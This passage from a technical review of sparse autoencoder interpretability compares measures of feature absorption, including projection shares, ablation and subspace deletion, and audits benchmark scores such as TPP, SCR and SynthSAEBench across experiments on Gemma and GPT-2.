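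Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents to find components that the directions share. It represented each direction with about four meta-latents. The direction for a rugby latent contained a component for sports and another for words starting with "R", and the direction for an Albert Einstein latent contained one for words starting with a capital "E". Absorption would produce this pattern, because a specific latent would also add information about its word's first letter, and the method needs no labelled words to find it. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and a language model wrote the meta-latents' descriptions. To confirm absorption, we would still have to check whether the general "R" latent fails to activate on "Rugby".

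### Deleting a subspace and retraining

All the tests so far leave the SAE's weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues instead trained a new SAE to find out whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They took the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed it from every activation, and trained the new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

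After Sun and colleagues deleted the dense subspace, the new SAEs learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAEs still learned many. They conclude that the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, since a training artefact should have reappeared in the new SAEs.

This experiment measured how often latents fire, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular feature. We could adapt it by deleting the main S latent's decoder direction from the activations, training a new SAE on the result, and looking for latents that detect S-words. If a new latent detects S-words about as well as the old one, including words we didn't use to choose it, the activations must also contain information about the first letter outside the deleted direction. If none does, the information may have been confined to that direction, or the new SAE may have failed to learn a latent for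 what was left.

New latents can also appear because the deletion freed capacity. In a similar experiment aimed at improving SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In three models, a standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents to help represent that direction on tokens with massive activations. The new SAEs reconstructed the other directions with 0.8 to 33.9 per cent less error in every model tested. A new latent in such an SAE may represent something that was already in the activations but that the old SAE had no room for.

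SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different latents even when nothing is deleted, so one retrained SAE is not enough. An adequate control would retrain several SAEs after no deletion and several more after deleting an unrelated subspace with the same number of dimensions and a similar share of the variance. The control by Sun and colleagues matched the number of latents, but latents that rarely fire probably account for less of the variance, so deleting them probably freed less capacity.

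## Testing the measures against each other and against known answers

For the word "short", projection shares and ablation pick out the same absorbing latent. But researchers developed both measures on first-letter spelling, so their agreement there is weak evidence about other features. A stronger test is to apply both to a new property, or to try a measure on artificial data whose features the experimenter has chosen.

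### Capitalisation

Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, applied both measures to capitalisation. He first repeated the spelling test on Gemma Scope SAEs. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents, the absorption rate averaged 3.2 per cent, falling from 12.7 per cent at an L0 of 22 to 1.0 per cent at an L0 of 445. These rates were about a third of SAEBench's, but the curve of absorption rate against L0 had the same shape, as did the curve for last letters.

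He then tried capitalised words, words in all capitals and common suffixes. Only capitalisation had hundreds of candidate tokens, presumably those on which the probe detects the feature but the main latent does not fire. The other properties had between 9 and 33, too few to estimate a rate reliably.

The two measures gave different results for capitalisation. The projection measure detected a single dominant substitute for the main latent on 12 per cent of 130 tokens (95 per cent confidence interval 7.7 to 19.1 per cent), compared with 3 per cent for random directions. The ablation measure detected none on any of 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

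The projection result is probably not due to chance, since the difference between 16 and 4 tokens in samples of 130 is nearly three standard errors. It is still weak compared with the spelling result, where the same measure gave 53 per cent.

Dvořák tested some simpler explanations for the zeros. Gemma 2 9B could tell whether a word was capitalised 91 per cent of the time, so there were correct answers for an ablation to damage. The ablation measure also still detected absorption in spelling at the same layer and L0, at a rate of 4.5 per cent. At that rate, we would expect about 12 absorbed tokens among the 273 tokens. Finally, he lowered the model's spelling accuracy to about 90 per cent by changing the number of solved examples in the prompt and corrupting some of them. The measure still detected absorption on 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of spelling tokens.

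The layer control does not rule out that the model moves information about capitalisation to the answer position at an earlier layer than it moves the first letter. If it does, ablating a latent at the word would not affect the capitalisation answer, even at a layer where the ablation still affects spelling. Replacing activations layer by layer, as researchers did for first letters, would show whether this happens.

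As spelling accuracy rose from 53 to 97 per cent, the ablation rate rose from 1.1 to 3.0 per cent, while the projection rate stayed at about 60 per cent. This makes sense, because only the ablation measure depends on the model's answer. A model that is bad at a task can therefore appear to have little absorption, so we shouldn't compare ablation rates between models unless their accuracy is similar.

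### A different rule from SAEBench's

Dvořák calls the projection measure the current SAEBench standard, but his figures use a dominance ratio of 3, which presumably means that the largest substitute must contribute at least three times as much as the second largest. SAEBench's yes/no rule uses only the minimum share of 0.4 and the cosine cutoff. Karvonen and colleagues replaced that rule with the fractional score in March 2025, but *AbsTopK* still described the yes/no rule in October 2025, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applies the same two thresholds.

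The two yes/no rules can disagree in either direction. If the largest substitute has a share of 0.45 and the next largest has 0.20, SAEBench's default rule counts the token as absorbed, but the ratio of 2.25 is too low for the ratio rule. With shares of 0.15 and 0.04, the ratio of 3.75 is high enough, but the largest share is far below SAEBench's threshold of 0.4. If Dvořák applied the ratio on top of SAEBench's thresholds, SAEBench's rule would flag at least as many tokens as his. If he applied it in place of the share threshold, SAEBench's rule could flag more or fewer. Scoring the same tokens under both rules would show which flags more.

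This is one independent report that has not been peer reviewed, and its main result rests on one property, one family of models and one kind of SAE. The two measures also cover different numbers of tokens, so they may not disagree about the same words. Dvořák announced an extension to TopK or Matryoshka SAEs and to a second property with enough data, but no follow-up seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

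### What the disagreement could mean

Dvořák thinks the projection measure over-reports. Capitalisation is common and occurs with many other features, such as personal names and the starts of sentences. An SAE may therefore mix a little of it into many latents, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. One of those latents can then have the largest share on a token without having replaced the main latent. The random-direction baseline doesn't rule this out, because it measures accidental overlap, not overlap between features that occur together.

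The ablation measure could instead be missing real use, because it excludes tokens with several similar proxies. Suppose five latents each supply a fifth of the capitalisation direction, and removing any one of them lowers the output measure by 0.6. No single latent stands out, so the ablation rate is zero, although removing all five might lower the output measure by 3.0. We could test for this by removing all the contributing latents at once, or by removing the whole probe direction at the word. If the model still correctly identifies whether the word is capitalised, it wasn't relying on that direction there.

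Both measures may also be right. A latent can encode the capitalisation of "Paris" without affecting the answer to a question about capital letters, because the model may get that answer another way.

I think this last reading is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the measures diverge for capitalisation and not for spelling. The joint ablation would help most with that. Both measures failed to find a dominant substitute for most of the missed tokens. This can happen in spelling too. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's words and that no other latent absorbed the rest.

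### Latents that align with a probe but do little

*Decodability is Not Causality*, from September 2026, includes the kind of joint ablation that the capitalisation comparison lacks. Its probe separates true statements from false ones. Gemma 2 9B Instruct reads a factual statement and an instruction to answer deceptively, then replies "True" or "False". The researchers ranked the 16,384 latents of a layer 20 SAE twice, once by how closely a latent's decoder direction aligns with the probe direction, and once by how sensitive the model's True/False preference is to a small change in the latent's activation. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 latents, though chance would give about 2.

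They then removed sets of 16 latents at the final token and counted how often the answer changed:

| Latents removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model uses that direction. But the 16 latents best aligned with it account for only about a third of the effect. Removing them changed the probe's output more than three times as much as removing the latents that ranked high on both lists, but changed the model's answers half as often. The size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers, since removing the best-aligned latents took away 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, against 5.7 per cent for the other set.

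The first row of the table is evidence for projection measures. The researchers chose the 16 latents in that row by combining alignment with activation, which is also how we compute a projection share. Only 3 of them were among the 16 best aligned. Ranking latents by cosine similarity alone failed here, and we already had reason to distrust that method because of the "short" latent.

The sets differ less on new data. The researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating latents high in both rankings changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for latents high only in alignment. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one main task.

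Joint ablation can hide effects that cancel each other. Removing the top 96 of the 126 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 31 per cent of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10 per cent, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. So if we removed every latent that contributes to capitalisation and the answer stayed the same, we would still have to check smaller sets.

### Latents that matter where the probe doesn't look

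Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why observation can't replace intervention. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every natural input, and later layers read only the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising this coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the actual effect is zero. A model that read only the first coordinate would produce the same activations and outputs on natural inputs, so no statistic computed from them, including correlations, probe weights and projection shares, can distinguish the two models.

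In their experiments, this October 2026 study used one SAE on each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included naming capital cities, giving a word's last letter and adding numbers. For each pair of a latent and a task, Guo and her or his co-authors trained a probe on the latent's decoder direction at the final token of the prompt. If β is the probe's weight and z̄ is the latent's average activation at that token, the probe predicts that zero-ablating the latent will change the output by

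predicted change = −β z̄

If a latent never fires at the final token, z̄ and the prediction are both zero. But the ablation also removes the latent from earlier tokens, where it may fire and affect the answer.

Of 548 pairs in which the ablation had a non-negligible estimated effect, 213 involved a latent that never fired at the final token. Guo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing their main results, and they set a low threshold for "non-negligible", which was anything more than a thousandth of a standard deviation in the log-probability of the answer, as estimated from gradients. Nearly all of the 213 pairs come from the two Gemma models, and only one comes from Llama.

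Averaging over all positions reduced the share of pairs in which the probe ignored the ablation to 2 per cent or less. However, the estimated effect was still typically only 6 to 30 per cent of what the new probes predicted, and it had the opposite sign in 16 to 54 per cent of pairs.

Silence is measured at each position, so a latent that is silent at the final token may be active earlier in the prompt. If we check only the final token and then ablate the latent at every position, we may find an effect and wrongly conclude that the silent-latent argument has failed.

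### Counting misses directly

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate the activations themselves, so they need no labels or probe. They choose 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, decide at random which features are present in each sample, and add the directions of those features together with varying strengths. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be present only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be present at a time. We expect absorption under these conditions.

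Researchers train an SAE on the activations alone and match each latent to the true feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction. Since they know when each feature was present, they can count every sample on which the latent should have fired but didn't.

Suppose a parent feature is present in 1,000 samples, and one of its children is present in 100 of them. The parent's latent misses 95 of those 100 samples and 9 of the other 900, so its recall is 0.896 overall, 0.05 when the child is present and 0.99 otherwise. This gap would be a clear sign of absorption if the child's latent also contained the parent's direction, which we can check exactly because we know that direction. If the misses were spread evenly over the children, a high threshold would be a more likely cause.

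The published results include only overall averages. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes on the same activations reached 0.974, with a recall of 0.968. As with real models, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. SAEs that pick their latents one at a time reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores.

These averages combine several failures. A dead latent lowers the average because it misses every case, and absorption lowers it too. The SAEs also have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which encourages hedging. Conditional recall, as in the example, would help separate these causes.

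SynthSAEBench shares the toy model's ambiguity between two separate features and a pair of alternatives. Most of its features vary in strength by only around 10 per cent, so an SAE that absorbs the parent loses little in reconstruction. The benchmark still counts absorption as an error, because its designers chose which features are the true ones. It is unknown whether a real model's features vary more, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set such properties realistically. They regard the benchmark as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when features are linear by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

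Known features can be used to validate a measure of what latents carry, but not a measure of how latents affect a language model's behaviour, because no language model uses these activations.

### An audit of two related scores

In May 2026, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used SynthSAEBench to check several SAEBench scores. Two of those scores measure how much ablating latents damages a probe rather than the model's answer.

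Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with probes for several related classes, such as professions. It removes the N latents whose ablation most damages one class's probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the damage to the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

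Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data and calculated the rank correlation between each score and two known answers. These are how well the decoder directions match the true features and how accurately the latents fire, measured by F1. Sparse probing, which predicts a label from a few latents without ablating anything, is included for comparison.

| Score | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with firing F1 |
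|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

TPP tended to be lower for SAEs whose latents fired more accurately. SCR did better at its standard setting, which removes ten latents (N = 10), but a perfect SAE, built from the true features, still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is possibly because the spurious feature occupies a single latent in the perfect SAE, so removing ten latents also removes nine that represent something else.

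The other checks used SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. At N = 500, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. TPP was also noisy. At N = 50, one SAE averaged 0.094 over five random seeds, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. Chanin recommends against using either score.

Sparse probing was the most reliable kind of score in the audit, but it doesn't detect misses well. Its correlation with firing F1 is moderate in the table and close to zero or negative for some other sets of features. A probe can use several latents and be fitted with its own threshold, so it can compensate for a latent that fires in the wrong places.

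The audit's results depend on how one builds the artificial data. Across reasonable variants of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with the direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, so one good result on artificial features is not enough to validate a score.

Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it diagnoses a specific failure and isn't meant to measure general quality. Neither the failures of TPP and SCR nor the good result for sparse probing therefore applies to it. Some of the same checks could also be used here, such as rerunning the score with different seeds or applying it to the perfect SAE, which has no absorption. A score that rises during training would not be suspicious, because absorption lowers the training loss and may really increase.

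Chance overlap would raise the SAEBench fraction even for the perfect SAE. If 25 latents fire equally strongly on each sample in 768 dimensions, the calculation used earlier for a spelling SAE gives an average fraction of about 0.13 with no absorption at all. The older yes/no rule would correctly give zero, because the main latent fires every time.
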